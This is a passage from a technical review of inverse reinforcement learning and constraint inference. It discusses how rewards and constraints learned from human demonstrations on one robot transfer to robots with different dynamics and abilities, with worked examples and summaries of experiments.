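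Now suppose the robot's wheels get stuck in mud. It makes the same two-step detour, but it will also take four or ten extra steps if it has to. An observer who thinks the robot merely dislikes mud will predict the wrong path when the detour is long. The robot can correct that prediction by telling the observer about its wheels, but only if its model represents the wheels' limits separately from the reward.

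Lee and colleagues didn't test whether separate limits make a robot easier to understand, because they assumed that people know everything about the robot except its reward weights. Their 216 online participants played three simple games. In each, they learned which features mattered, watched five to seven demonstrations and predicted the robot's path in six new settings. They were right 86% of the time in easy settings, 71% in medium ones and 40% in hard ones. A setting was hard if few of the rewards a person might still consider possible would produce the correct path.

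The researchers also tried choosing demonstrations that would contradict what a person expected at that point. This raised success in hard settings from 37% to 44% but lowered it in easy ones from 90% to 83%, and participants reported more mental effort. The method made no significant difference overall. Even people who had no hidden limits to work out got most of the hard settings wrong, so separating the limits would remove only one of the obstacles to understanding a robot.

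People also find it hard to see what a robot has failed to learn. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, participants often misidentified the feature the robot was unsure about when they watched it act out what it had learned. When they heard the feature named, nearly all said they had concentrated on it, but this didn't reduce their workload. Five of the twelve participants liked hearing the feature named best, five liked the acted-out motion best, and two preferred a request with no guidance.

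### Do the remaining weights describe only the person?

Constraints taken from a robot's data sheet describe the robot, but a constraint inferred from demonstrations may describe both the person and the robot. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, not the states in which failure has happened.

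Suppose a 2,000 kg vehicle and a 500 kg vehicle drive towards the same wall, and the driver's only rule is not to hit it. Both vehicles have brakes that exert 4,000 newtons, so the heavy one decelerates at 2 m/s² and the light one at 8 m/s². A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop.

| Speed | Heavy vehicle stops in | Light vehicle stops in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.06 m |
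| 2 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 m |
| 4 m/s | 4 m | 1 m |

If the heavy vehicle is 3 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, braking can no longer prevent a crash, so a careful driver never gets into that position. From the same distance and speed, the light vehicle could still stop with 2 m to spare.

Engineers call the states in which the rule is already broken the failure set, and the states from which breaking it is unavoidable the backward reachable tube. The proof has three steps:

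1. A driver who enters the tube will end up in the failure set, so avoiding the failure set means avoiding the tube. The tube includes the failure set, so the reverse is also true. A driver with the rule "don't hit the wall" and one with the rule "stay out of the tube" therefore drive identically.
2. The inference method compares the demonstrator with a learner that has no constraint. It scores each state by c(s) = log(how often the learner visits s / how often the demonstrator does).
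3. The learner's behaviour is partly random, so it sometimes visits every state. The demonstrator visits every state outside the tube and none inside it. The score is therefore infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else, which makes the tube the inferred constraint.

The proof assumes a perfect learning algorithm and a demonstrator who covers all the safe states. At speed v, the inferred constraint is to stay at least v²/4 metres from the wall for the heavy vehicle and v²/16 metres for the light one. Someone reading the heavy vehicle's constraint might conclude that the driver likes to keep 4 m away at 4 m/s, although the driver's rule doesn't depend on speed.

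The researchers checked the result with a simulated car and a round obstacle. They trained expert drivers for an agile car and for one that could turn and change speed less, and collected about 200 demonstrations. The inferred constraints resembled the tubes that a standard solver computed from the true obstacle. The less agile car had the larger constraint, while the agile car's was close to the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier methods seemed to recover the person's rule because that work often used agile systems.

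Their result affects any rule that the designer has to infer, but not a top speed that the designer has measured. Knowing how hard the heavy vehicle can brake doesn't help infer the rule, because "don't hit the wall" and "stay v²/4 metres away" produce the same driving on that vehicle. Transferable Constraint Learning and MOCI also split a model into parts, but they don't fully separate what the person wants from what the robot can do.

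### Getting the person's rule back

Qadri and colleagues propose two remedies but test neither. One is to collect demonstrations on systems with different dynamics, infer a constraint for each, and forbid only the states that every constraint forbids. With the two vehicles, the result is the light one's constraint, v²/16, which is closer to the driver's rule. Adding vehicles with better brakes would bring it closer still. But if any one constraint wrongly allows a dangerous state, the combined constraint allows it too, so each new vehicle also adds a chance of forbidding too little.

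The other remedy is to infer the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. Suppose the constraint can depend on distance to the wall but not on speed. If the heavy vehicle sometimes creeps right up to the wall, no distance above zero can be forbidden, so the only remaining rule is not to hit the wall. But this constraint can't represent a driver who really wants more room at high speed, so the designer has to assume in advance that no such driver exists. This is one of the "normative assumptions" that Armstrong and Mindermann say can't be inferred from behaviour. Qadri and colleagues add that the robot that later uses the constraint must be able to match the demonstrator's features, a condition that also matters for transfer.

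Even a perfect constraint wouldn't guarantee that the weights reflect only what people want, because a robot can make something difficult without making it impossible. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, which gives each feature its own β, lists physical difficulty among the reasons for a low value. A robot can't tell a low β from a low weight using demonstrations, because they depend only on the product of the two. If an arm is awkward to hold level, people will tilt the cup more often, and the robot may conclude that they care less about spills. A constraint can't account for this, because it is still possible to hold the arm level.

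The robot in that study assumed a high β for any feature it had just named. When the researchers made the same assumption for all three kinds of request, the three no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit of naming the feature therefore came from what the robot could assume about the person's attention.

### One preference, many sets of weights

Even if the limits are known, the person pays full attention and the weights are correct, the weights may still be hard to read, because different rewards can express the same preference. The delivery robot of Lee and colleagues has weights of −3 for mud, 3.5 for recharging its battery and −1 for each step. The scale is arbitrary, so a single weight has no meaning by itself, and the researchers rewrite these three as about −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21.

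The reward can also change shape without changing the preference. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping. This means choosing a number Φ(s) for every state, called its potential, and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move:

new reward = old reward + Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

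Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every second it takes to reach a desk 12 steps away. There is no discounting, and the potential Φ is minus the number of steps left, so it is zero at the end of the trip.

| What the robot does for one second | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards the desk | −1 | 0 |
| Stands still | −1 | −1 |
| Steps away from the desk | −1 | −2 |

The new reward adds exactly 12 points to every trip that reaches the desk, so it ranks the trips in the same order as the old one, even though the old reward looks like a dislike of waiting and the new one like a dislike of retreating. The two stay equivalent on a robot with different dynamics, so changing robots wouldn't reveal which one the person "really" had. The paper's method searches the equivalent rewards for one that minimises an objective chosen by the designer, so that the result is easier to visualise.

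Labelling the parts of a reward may not be enough either. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 people studied an agent that played a simple strategy game. One explanation used bars to show how much reward of each type the agent expected, and another mapped what it was attending to. Only people who saw both had significantly better mental models of the agent than people who saw neither. In a longer account of the study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues report that the combination also required disproportionate mental effort. In some situations, people who saw both were worse than every other group at predicting the agent's next action.

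## When a learned reward should hold on another robot

A reward that nobody can read may still lead a new robot to the right behaviour, and one that looks sensible may not. Suppose a designer replaces the slow arm with a faster one. The reward learned on the old arm should hold on the new one under four conditions:

1. It scores things that both arms affect, such as where the cup goes.
2. It doesn't contain the old arm's dynamics.
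3. The demonstrations settle how the person ranks motions that only the new arm can make.
4. The designer replaces the old arm's limits with the new arm's and keeps the person's rules.

### Scoring what both robots affect

Suppose a reward is learned on an arm with seven joints and reused on an arm with three. A reward for keeping the fifth joint at 40° can't be used on the new arm, which has no fifth joint, but a reward for keeping the coffee cup 30 cm from the laptop applies to both. Some features exist on both arms but mean different things. If the reward scores speed as a fraction of the arm's maximum, "half speed" is 0.1 metres per second on an arm that can reach 0.2, and 0.5 on an arm that can reach 1. Speed in metres per second is safer, because whether the coffee spills depends on how the cup moves.

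Theories of transfer usually assume that the old and new environments have the same states and actions. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026), for example, does so and lets the dynamics, the discount factor and the randomness of the behaviour differ. For two arms with different joints, a designer could come close to meeting this assumption by describing states in terms of the cup and the table, and actions in terms of the hand's movement. The joints would then matter only by limiting what the hand can do.

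### How a reward absorbs the old robot's dynamics

Potential shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. With a discount factor γ and a potential Φ, it adds the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. This stays harmless on a new robot if the reward depends on the state that the robot actually reaches. But many learned rewards score only a state and an action. The learner then has to fill in the next state, and the only one it knows about is the one the old robot would have reached. If T(s, a) is that state, the learned reward is

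r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the learned reward r̂ need not be equivalent to the true reward r when the same actions lead to different states on a new robot.

In the desk example, the robot starts 12 steps from the desk and loses 1 point for every second it takes. The old robot's wheels spin on the spot at full throttle, and the new robot has better tyres. Rewards are not discounted, and Φ is again minus the number of steps left.

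| Command | Old robot moves | New robot moves | True reward per second | Learned reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half throttle | 1 step | 1 step | −1 | 0 |
| Full throttle | 0 steps | 2 steps | −1 | −1 |

Half throttle is the best choice for the old robot under both rewards. On the new robot, the true reward for the whole trip is −6 at full throttle and −12 at half, so full throttle is better. The learned reward is −6 at full throttle and 0 at half, so the robot chooses half throttle and takes 12 seconds for a trip it could make in 6. The learned reward penalizes full throttle only because it achieved nothing on the old robot, not because the person dislikes it. If the learned reward had been based on the state the robot actually reached, full throttle would have earned 1 point per second on the new robot, and the robot would have chosen it.

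*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, without restrictions on the reward, a reward learned on one robot is never guaranteed to transfer to another with different dynamics, even if the dynamics differ in only one state. This holds whether people follow the noisy-choice model or always choose the best option. Changing the discount factor also removes the guarantee, unless actions have no effect on what happens.

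The proof covers even tiny differences in dynamics, because the demonstrations don't determine the size of a hidden reward term. Some terms average zero under the old dynamics, so adding any multiple of them leaves the old robot's behaviour unchanged. Under slightly different dynamics the average is no longer zero, and a large enough multiple outweighs everything the person wants. The theorem concerns the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, but a learning algorithm may well find a better one.

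### Rewards that score only states

Fu and colleagues propose learning a reward that depends only on the state, which leaves no room for T(s, a). Their argument is easiest to follow when each action has a certain result:

1. Suppose the true reward r(s) and the learned reward r′(s) both score only states and produce the same behaviour on the old robot. They can then differ only by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
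2. That difference has to be the same whichever action the robot takes in s. Every state that the robot can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same potential.
3. If one state leads to both x and y, and another leads to both y and z, then x, y and z all have the same potential. When such links connect all the states, Φ is the same everywhere.
4. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best under any dynamics.

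Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the robot's, while the robot learns to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. The network scores each step from state s to state s′ as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function h captures the shaping, and the designer keeps only g as the reward.

In early tests on small random problems with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state, and this reward led to the best behaviour under new dynamics. When g also depended on the action, the behaviour was only slightly better than random. In a simulated maze, the researchers moved the gap in a wall to the other side after training. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while the other methods tried to follow the old route, which was now blocked. A state-only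 reward also got a simulated four-legged robot moving with two of its legs disabled.

The argument requires the true reward to depend only on the state, a condition that *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats. A preference for moving a cup slowly meets this condition because speed is part of the state, but a preference for low motor torque may not, because torque is usually an action. Restricting the learned reward to the state can also make learning harder. On a simulated running task where the robot stayed the same, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

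The chain of links in the third step also breaks for the slow arm, which can't enter any state where the cup moves fast. Nothing links those states to the rest, so their potential can take any value. A state-only reward learned on the slow arm can therefore be correct for every slow motion but arbitrary for fast ones.

Hao and colleagues instead remove the ambiguity with an assumption, which lets the reward depend on actions as well as states. The designer chooses a reference way of acting and sets its average reward in every state. For example, they might decide that doing nothing always earns zero. This picks out one reward among all those that fit, but that reward will transfer well only if the designer's choice was a good one.

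Their guarantee also requires the demonstrations to cover the states that the best behaviour on the new robot would visit, so it doesn't help with the quick pass either. When the guarantee does apply and the designer already knows the new robot, they recommend learning the reward and planning for that robot together. If the designer learns the reward first, errors in it carry over into the plan. Doing both together cancels the main effect of one kind of error, though others remain, and tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment were consistent with this.

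### The slow arm's reward on a faster arm

The faster arm can pass the seated person in all three ways: A (quick and close), B (slow and wide) and C (quick and wide). Before the upgrade, the person demonstrated B three times on the slow arm, which couldn't do C. Under reward 1, the person dislikes waiting and values clearance. Under reward 2, the person likes slow motion. A robot that ignored the slow arm's limit when inferring the reward now assigns 93% probability to reward 2, while one that accounted for the limit still assigns 50% to each.

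| Motion | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Expected reward, limit forgotten | Expected reward, limit included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.93 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.5 |

The robot that left out the limit chooses B. If the person has reward 1, they wait 8 seconds for a pass that the new arm could make just as safely in 4. The robot has little reason to ask, because the answer would raise its expected reward only from 1.93 to 2. For the robot that included the limit, B and C tie, and the answer would raise its expected reward by half a point.

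If the person demonstrates C on the new arm, the 50:50 robot's belief in reward 1 rises to 76%, just as it did after a request for C, and the robot switches to C. The belief of the robot that forgot the limit rises only from 7% to 19%, so it keeps choosing B. It needs three demonstrations of C before it switches.

A demonstration of B on the new arm would also be informative, raising the belief in reward 2 from 50% to 70%, although the same motion on the slow arm did not change that belief. The two arms give the person different motions to choose from. Going from reward 1 to reward 2 adds 0.5 to the weight on each second and takes 5 off the weight on each metre of clearance. On the slow arm, B takes 4 seconds longer than A and passes 0.4 metres wider, so the change adds 2 points and removes 2, and B stays one point better than A. On the new arm, the person can also choose C, which is as wide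 as B and as quick as A. B and C differ only in time, so the changes in the two weights do not cancel when the person chooses between them.

### How different the robots have to be

Demonstrations on two robots rule out more rewards than demonstrations on one. Each robot has its own set of shaping terms that leave its behaviour unchanged. If one reward has to explain demonstrations on both, only the terms in both sets remain undetermined. Constants are always in both sets. If the sets share nothing else, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant, and that reward will hold under any dynamics.

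*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a test for this:

rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

P⁰ and P¹ are tables of the two robots' transition probabilities, |S| is the number of states, and E is a matrix that assigns each state's value to every action in that state. The paper also shows that the reward can't be fully recovered when the state includes things no robot can influence, such as the weather. Both robots face the same weather, so a shaping term that depends only on the weather is in both sets. The term wouldn't affect a third robot in the same weather either, so this needn't matter.

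The rank test assumes that the learner knows exactly how each demonstrator would act in every state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the test can mislead a designer who has only a finite set of recordings. Their two-state example amounts to two vehicles that drift between two places while their steering has almost no effect. The person wants to be in the second place, but presses the buttons almost at random because the controls hardly matter. The opposite reward explains this behaviour nearly as well. The vehicles still pass the rank test as long as the steering of one of them has a tiny effect. A third vehicle that steers properly would head for the wrong place if it were given the opposite reward.

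Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the robots are. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the demonstrators act almost as well as possible but give every action some probability, and that every way of behaving visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. A reward transfers with error ε if the best behaviour under it falls at most ε short of the best possible under the true reward. For demonstrations on two robots, they prove that the learned reward transfers to any third one with

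ε = ε̂ / (η · σ · sin²(θ₂ / 2))

Here ε̂ is how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour under the learned reward, and η and σ depend on the size of the problem and the randomness of the behaviour. The angle θ₂ measures how different the two sets of shaping terms are. It ranges from zero, when they share anything besides constants, to 90°. When the angle is small, halving it roughly quadruples the possible error.

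With demonstrations on only one robot, the reward transfers to a robot with dynamics P with

ε = (2 / η) · max(2ε̂ / σ, D² · sin²θ_max)

where D is the largest distance between any two rewards the designer considers possible, and θ_max is the largest angle between the old and new robots' sets. A single robot is therefore enough if the new one is similar and the designer can accept some loss. This doesn't contradict the proof that transfer can never be guaranteed, because a finite D rules out the huge hidden terms on which that proof relies.

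The bounds are very loose. For the usual kind of randomness, the first one has a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power 2 + 1/(1 − γ). With four actions and γ = 0.9, that factor alone is about 17 million. The bound also gets worse as people become more consistent, because someone who almost never makes a mistake shows little about how they rank the alternatives. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that these are worst-case bounds.

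Their experiment shows the same tendency at a more realistic scale of error. They simulated two demonstrators in a grid, with wind pushing one north and the other east. They tested the learned reward in a south wind, and with no wind but rearranged controls. The reward transferred better when stronger winds made the two demonstrators' dynamics more different. These results are early, and each simulated demonstrator gave between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than a person would.

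The slow arm violates one of the assumptions because it never visits the states in which the cup moves fast. Neither bound covers transferring a reward learned on that arm to a faster one.

### Choosing which robot to learn from

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every state is visited and lets the learner choose the dynamics for each new demonstration. A laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled person's time. A designer with a fast arm could also cap its speed in software, making it behave like several arms with different top speeds.

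They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the weights are below a known size, and that the person chooses by a version of the noisy-choice model with a known β. If β is wrong, the guarantees still hold with an extra error. The method works as follows:

1. The learner asks for demonstrations under each of the available dynamics in turn, until its estimate of the weights is reliable enough to guide its choices.
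2. For each of the dynamics, it calculates how much the best behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly. Demonstrations reveal most about the weights that change behaviour most. If a change in the weights has no effect, as with the swap between time and clearance on the slow arm, no number of demonstrations will reveal it.
3. It compares this with what it already knows, and asks for the next demonstrations where they would add most.
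4. It updates its estimate and goes back to the second step.

Suppose the learner has gone through n rounds with m demonstrations each. If the first phase took up at most half of the rounds and m isn't too large, then the loss under the worst of the available dynamics is at most about

d* · d / (n · m)

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of independent directions in the weights that the available dynamics can reveal between them, and d* is a version of d adjusted for how noisy the demonstrations are. The number of available dynamics doesn't appear in the formula. If the learner keeps taking them in turn, the analysis guarantees only a loss that grows with their number, because it wastes demonstrations on dynamics that have nothing more to reveal.

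For a robot outside the available set, the bound has an extra term:

g(P) · B²

B is the largest size the weights can have, and g(P) measures how much the best behaviour on that robot depends on directions that none of the available dynamics reveal. More demonstrations don't reduce this term. If the set contains only the slow arm, the doubt about pace will remain even after a thousand demonstrations, so the designer has to add a faster arm or ask the person.

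Villin and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a choice of ten dynamics, and the researchers measured its worst loss on 1,000 new dynamics. The table gives that loss multiplied by 100. In the middle column, the ten training dynamics all differed from each other by similar amounts, while in the last column some were alike and others were very different.

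| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after taking turns | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learning a reward from one of the ten | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one of the ten | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the dynamics differed evenly, learning from several of them mattered more than choosing which ones to learn from. Active choice helped most when they differed unevenly, and it made no difference when all ten gave the same information. A reward learned under one set of dynamics did worse than copying the actions, so inferring a reward doesn't in itself help if the demonstrations can't show which reward is right.

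In a second test, with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze the simulated person wanders evenly, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another. A robot that can't do a task may be useful in the same way. If a person most wants the plates at the back of the top shelf, an arm that can't reach there will never show that, but it can show their second choice.

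All these demonstrations came from programs that acted almost as well as possible under whatever dynamics the learner picked. But a person who has just switched to a faster arm may not know that it can do C and may keep demonstrating B out of habit. The method would treat this as evidence that they like slow motion. A designer should let people find out what a new robot can do before asking them for demonstrations on it.

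### Penalties and constraints on the new robot

A designer also has to decide how another robot should treat what the person avoids. A robot can learn either a penalty or a constraint from the same demonstrations, and the two produce the same behavior until something changes.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two routes. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10 points, and the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer route. A learner can explain this by forbidding the state, or by giving it any penalty greater than 1, say 1.5. In a new environment, the longer route earns only 8 points. With the penalty, the shorter route is worth 8.5, so the robot takes it and enters the state. With the constraint, it still takes the longer route. A larger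 penalty would have worked here, but for any penalty, some environment offers enough reward to outweigh it.

Yue and colleagues found that constraints take more data to learn than rewards but transfer more safely. Their upper bound on the number of samples is larger for a constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. The extra data is needed to identify which of the actions that the demonstrator never took would have earned more reward. The method marks those actions as forbidden, because a good demonstrator must have had some reason not to take them.

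For hard constraints, the learned constraint provably rules out every forbidden action that would have helped both robots. It may not cover actions that help only the new one. Suppose an owner doesn't want a delivery robot to cross the lawn, but the old robot's wheels slip on grass, so crossing would have saved it no time. The demonstrations then don't reveal the owner's rule. A new robot with better tyres would save time by crossing, and the learned constraint wouldn't stop it.

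The guarantee doesn't hold for constraints on averages, such as energy per trip, because a robot can offset a high-energy action by using less energy elsewhere. The learned cost still works better than a penalty when the task reward changes. Yue and colleagues also show that a safe robot can still perform poorly. A robot that avoids everything the demonstrator never did will be safe but nearly useless. Their bound on the lost reward depends on the same largest angle between the old and new dynamics, so constraints also transfer best to a robot with similar dynamics.

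One experiment compared learned penalties with learned constraints in four small grid worlds. After training, the chance of a random move was raised from 5% to 10%, and the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. The penalties were quicker to learn in the original grids, but in the changed grids they led the robot into forbidden squares. The constraints kept the robot out of those squares and let it earn as much reward as a demonstrator trained in the changed grids.

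These tests favour constraints partly because the demonstrators really had constraints. Suppose someone guides an arm round a laptop, and the detour loses 4 points for the extra time. The demonstrations show only that the person's objection to crossing the keyboard outweighs those 4 points. If the detour loses 12 points on a new, bulkier arm, the demonstrations don't show whether the person would still want it.

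| The person's objection | Robot with a learned penalty of 5 | Robot with a learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A preference worth 10 points | Crosses, as the person would want | Takes the detour and loses 2 points |
| A rule | Crosses and breaks the rule | Takes the detour, as the person would want |

A penalty is better when the person would make the trade, when demonstrations are scarce, or when the robot and task will stay much the same. A constraint is better when the person has a rule and the new robot has more to gain by breaking it. If the designer doesn't know which applies, the constraint is safer to carry over, because wrongly using a constraint loses the robot 2 points here, while wrongly using a penalty leads it to break the person's rule. The robot can then ask whether the person would accept the crossing to save time.

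A limit of the old robot should not carry over to the new one, whether it was learned as part of the reward or as a constraint. A constraint holds however much the new robot could gain by breaking it, which is useful for rules but would keep a faster arm at the old arm's speed. The designer should delete the old speed limit and take the new one from the faster arm's data sheet. The part of a learned constraint that comes from the old robot's dynamics, such as the long distance a vehicle with weak brakes has to keep from a wall, should not carry over either.

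## Tests of transfer between robots with different abilities

Several research groups have transferred what one robot learned to another with a different body. Some transferred constraints, some a reward function, and some a description of the finished task. Most of the experiments ran in simulation, and in most the experimenters decided what counted as good behaviour.

### Constraints

A designer who follows the conditions for transfer keeps the task's constraints and swaps the old robot's limits for the new one's. In 2017, Pérez-D’Arpino and Shah, in *C-LEARN*, did this with four tasks. They taught the tasks to Optimus, a two-armed robot on a mobile base, and moved them to Atlas, a humanoid that has to balance on two legs. One task was to hold a box steady with one hand while the other pulled out a cylinder. Another was to lift a tray with both hands and keep it level. The method works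 as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot's hands through a 3D interface and marks the poses that matter. They give seven demonstrations of each way of grasping an object, with the object in a different place each time.
2. The method groups similar poses and measures how much the hand's position and angle vary relative to the object. If the angle hardly varies, it becomes a constraint, such as "keep the hand perpendicular to the cylinder". If the position varies a lot, the method stores a region in which the hand has to be.
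3. The operator demonstrates the whole task once. The method matches the grasps with the constraints it has stored, and checks which constraints still hold in the later steps. For example, the cylinder has to move in a straight line as it comes out.
4. A planner looks for joint movements that satisfy these constraints and the robot's own limits.

The first three steps describe hands and objects rather than joints, so the researchers changed only the last step to move a task to Atlas. They added Atlas's joint limits and the condition that its centre of mass stays above its feet.

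The real Optimus completed 35 of 40 attempts by itself, and all 40 when an operator could make small adjustments. Atlas completed all four tasks in each of ten layouts, but only in a simulation that modeled positions and not forces, and the planner didn't check for collisions. Without the learned straight-line constraint, Atlas's plans failed to complete the task.

The second step could still treat a robot's limit as a constraint of the task. If Optimus could hold its hand at only one angle near the cylinder, the angle would never vary, and the method would impose it on Atlas too. Pérez-D'Arpino and Shah also consider only slow tasks in which momentum doesn't matter, so their method doesn't cover pace.

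*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) replaces Scobee and Sastry's list of candidate constraints with a neural network that gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The method trains a robot to earn a known task reward within the current constraint, then adjusts the network to allow what the demonstrator does and forbid what only the robot does. An extra term discourages the network from forbidding more than necessary.

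The source robot was Ant, which has four simulated legs and earned reward for moving away from its starting point. Ant walks backwards more easily than forwards, so the researchers forbade it to go more than 3 units behind the start. They then applied the learned constraint to two other simulated robots, an Ant with two legs disabled and a much simpler robot called Point. Point earned reward for moving in a circle that lay partly in the forbidden area.

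Both new robots did as well as an expert that knew the rule. Two rival methods also kept them out of the forbidden area, but the robots got less reward than a robot that ignored the rule, because the rival constraints forbade too much. One of these rivals, a version of GAIL, had done as well as the new method on the original Ant. A test on the original robot therefore can't show whether a constraint is too tight for other robots.

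The success with Point also depended on a choice the researchers made by hand. Because Point has no legs, they trained the network on Ant's position alone, so the learned constraint couldn't depend on Ant's joints. The forbidden area was also an easy case for transfer because it was a rule about the floor, unrelated to either robot's abilities.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) analyses how the source robot's abilities affect what it can learn, though the paper does not transfer a constraint between robots. Its method assumes that the designer knows the robot's dynamics, its control limits and the cost that the demonstrator minimises. Like the method of Zhang and colleagues, it treats better trajectories that the demonstrator passed up, here those with a lower cost, as evidence of a constraint. In a small grid, four demonstrations alone left 256 possible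 forbidden regions, and adding the lower-cost trajectories reduced these to 3.

If the robot moves at most a distance Δx per time step, the method can be certain only about forbidden states within Δx of the region's edge. With steps of a tenth of a second, an arm with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second moves at most 2 cm per step, so the method can identify at most the outer 2 cm of the region. A new arm that reaches 1 metre per second can move 10 cm per step. If its planner checks only the end of each step, the arm could jump over this layer and stop deeper in the region. The designer can fill in the interior by assuming, say, that the region has no holes, but then the method is no longer guaranteed never to forbid an allowed state.

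In another test, the method learned from a single demonstration exactly how steep a slope a wheeled robot must avoid. The limit exists because the robot would slip, so it should not carry over to a robot with better tyres. But the demonstration doesn't show whether the limit comes from slipping or from an owner's rule against driving on slopes.

The tray-carrying tests of Transferable Constraint Learning varied the problem and the object, so they add little about differences in ability.

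### Rewards

When an ant-like robot loses the use of two legs, its joints move differently, but its body still travels in much the same way. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, use this to learn a reward that doesn't depend on which legs work. Their method, TraIRL, needs demonstrations from at least two robots:

1. One network, the encoder, compresses the states of all the source robots into the same short list of numbers. Each robot has its own decoder, which tries to rebuild the original state from the list. Sharing the encoder encourages it to keep what the robots have in common.
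2. Another network learns to tell the demonstrators' compressed states from those of a robot in training.
3. A reward function scores the compressed states. The method adjusts it until a robot that maximises it visits the same compressed states as the demonstrators.
4. A new robot learns to act by maximising this reward, with no demonstrations of its own.

The tests used Ant and Half Cheetah, a simulated runner with two legs. The table gives the average score on the simulator's own reward. The best competing method was I2L, an earlier method designed to handle differences in dynamics.

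| Source robots | Target robot | Best rival | TraIRL | Expert on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah with its front leg disabled, and with its rear leg disabled | Half Cheetah with both legs working | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
| Ant with legs 1 and 2 disabled, and with legs 0 and 3 disabled | Ant with legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| The same two Ants | Ant with legs 0 and 2 disabled | 2,618 | 3,157 | 3,591 |

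Half Cheetah is the more useful test because the new robot could do more than either robot it learned from. It ran better than both expert demonstrators, which scored 5,052 and 5,499 with their disabled legs. But the demonstrators used both legs between them, whereas a fast arm can't learn about fast motion by combining demonstrations from two slow arms. In a harder test, a Half Cheetah with both legs working scored 5,379 using a reward learned from the two Ants and at most one example from that Half Cheetah.

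TraIRL's theory also implies where it would fail, because its guarantee holds only if the best behaviour on the new robot visits nearly the same compressed states as the demonstrators did. In the slow-arm example, a person who dislikes waiting and values clearance would want the slow wide pass from the slow arm and the quick wide pass from the fast one. If the compressed states include speed, the two passes visit different states and the guarantee doesn't apply, but if they leave speed out, the reward can't capture the person's preference about it.

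Gui and Doshi measured how far apart the robots' behaviour was, both before and after compression. For Half Cheetah, the distance between the source with a disabled rear leg and the target fell from 2.83 to 0.62. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two distances have different units and compression could shrink all distances.

TraIRL was also tested on transferring a reward from feeding a person to scratching an itch, using the same simulated Sawyer arm for both tasks. It scored −3.8, compared with −10.1 for the best competing method and −1.2 for an expert, but the researchers had to add a bonus for reaching the right spot. *ConTraIRL*, a 2026 paper on transferable IRL, splits the learned abstraction into separate factors.

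In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) learn a reward from videos. A person ranks sets of three videos, and their method, RAPL, then adjusts a pre-trained vision network so that the network places videos close together when the person likes them about equally. The robot's reward is how closely its own images match those of a video the person likes.

In these tests, a program with a fixed reward function did the ranking. In one simulated task, the robot had to push objects to a goal while keeping them together. A robot with a short stick succeeded only about 60% of the time. A robot with a longer stick, using a reward learned from the short stick's videos, succeeded about 80% of the time. The short stick's clumsiness did not carry over into the learned reward as a preference.

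The researchers also trained RAPL on videos of a simulated Franka arm and used the learned reward on a simulated Kuka arm. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of moments in a video matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Method | Franka, as in training | Kuka, new arm |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Learning a reward directly from the same rankings | 0.38 | 0.31 |
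| Best of four general-purpose vision networks | 0.19 | 0.12 |

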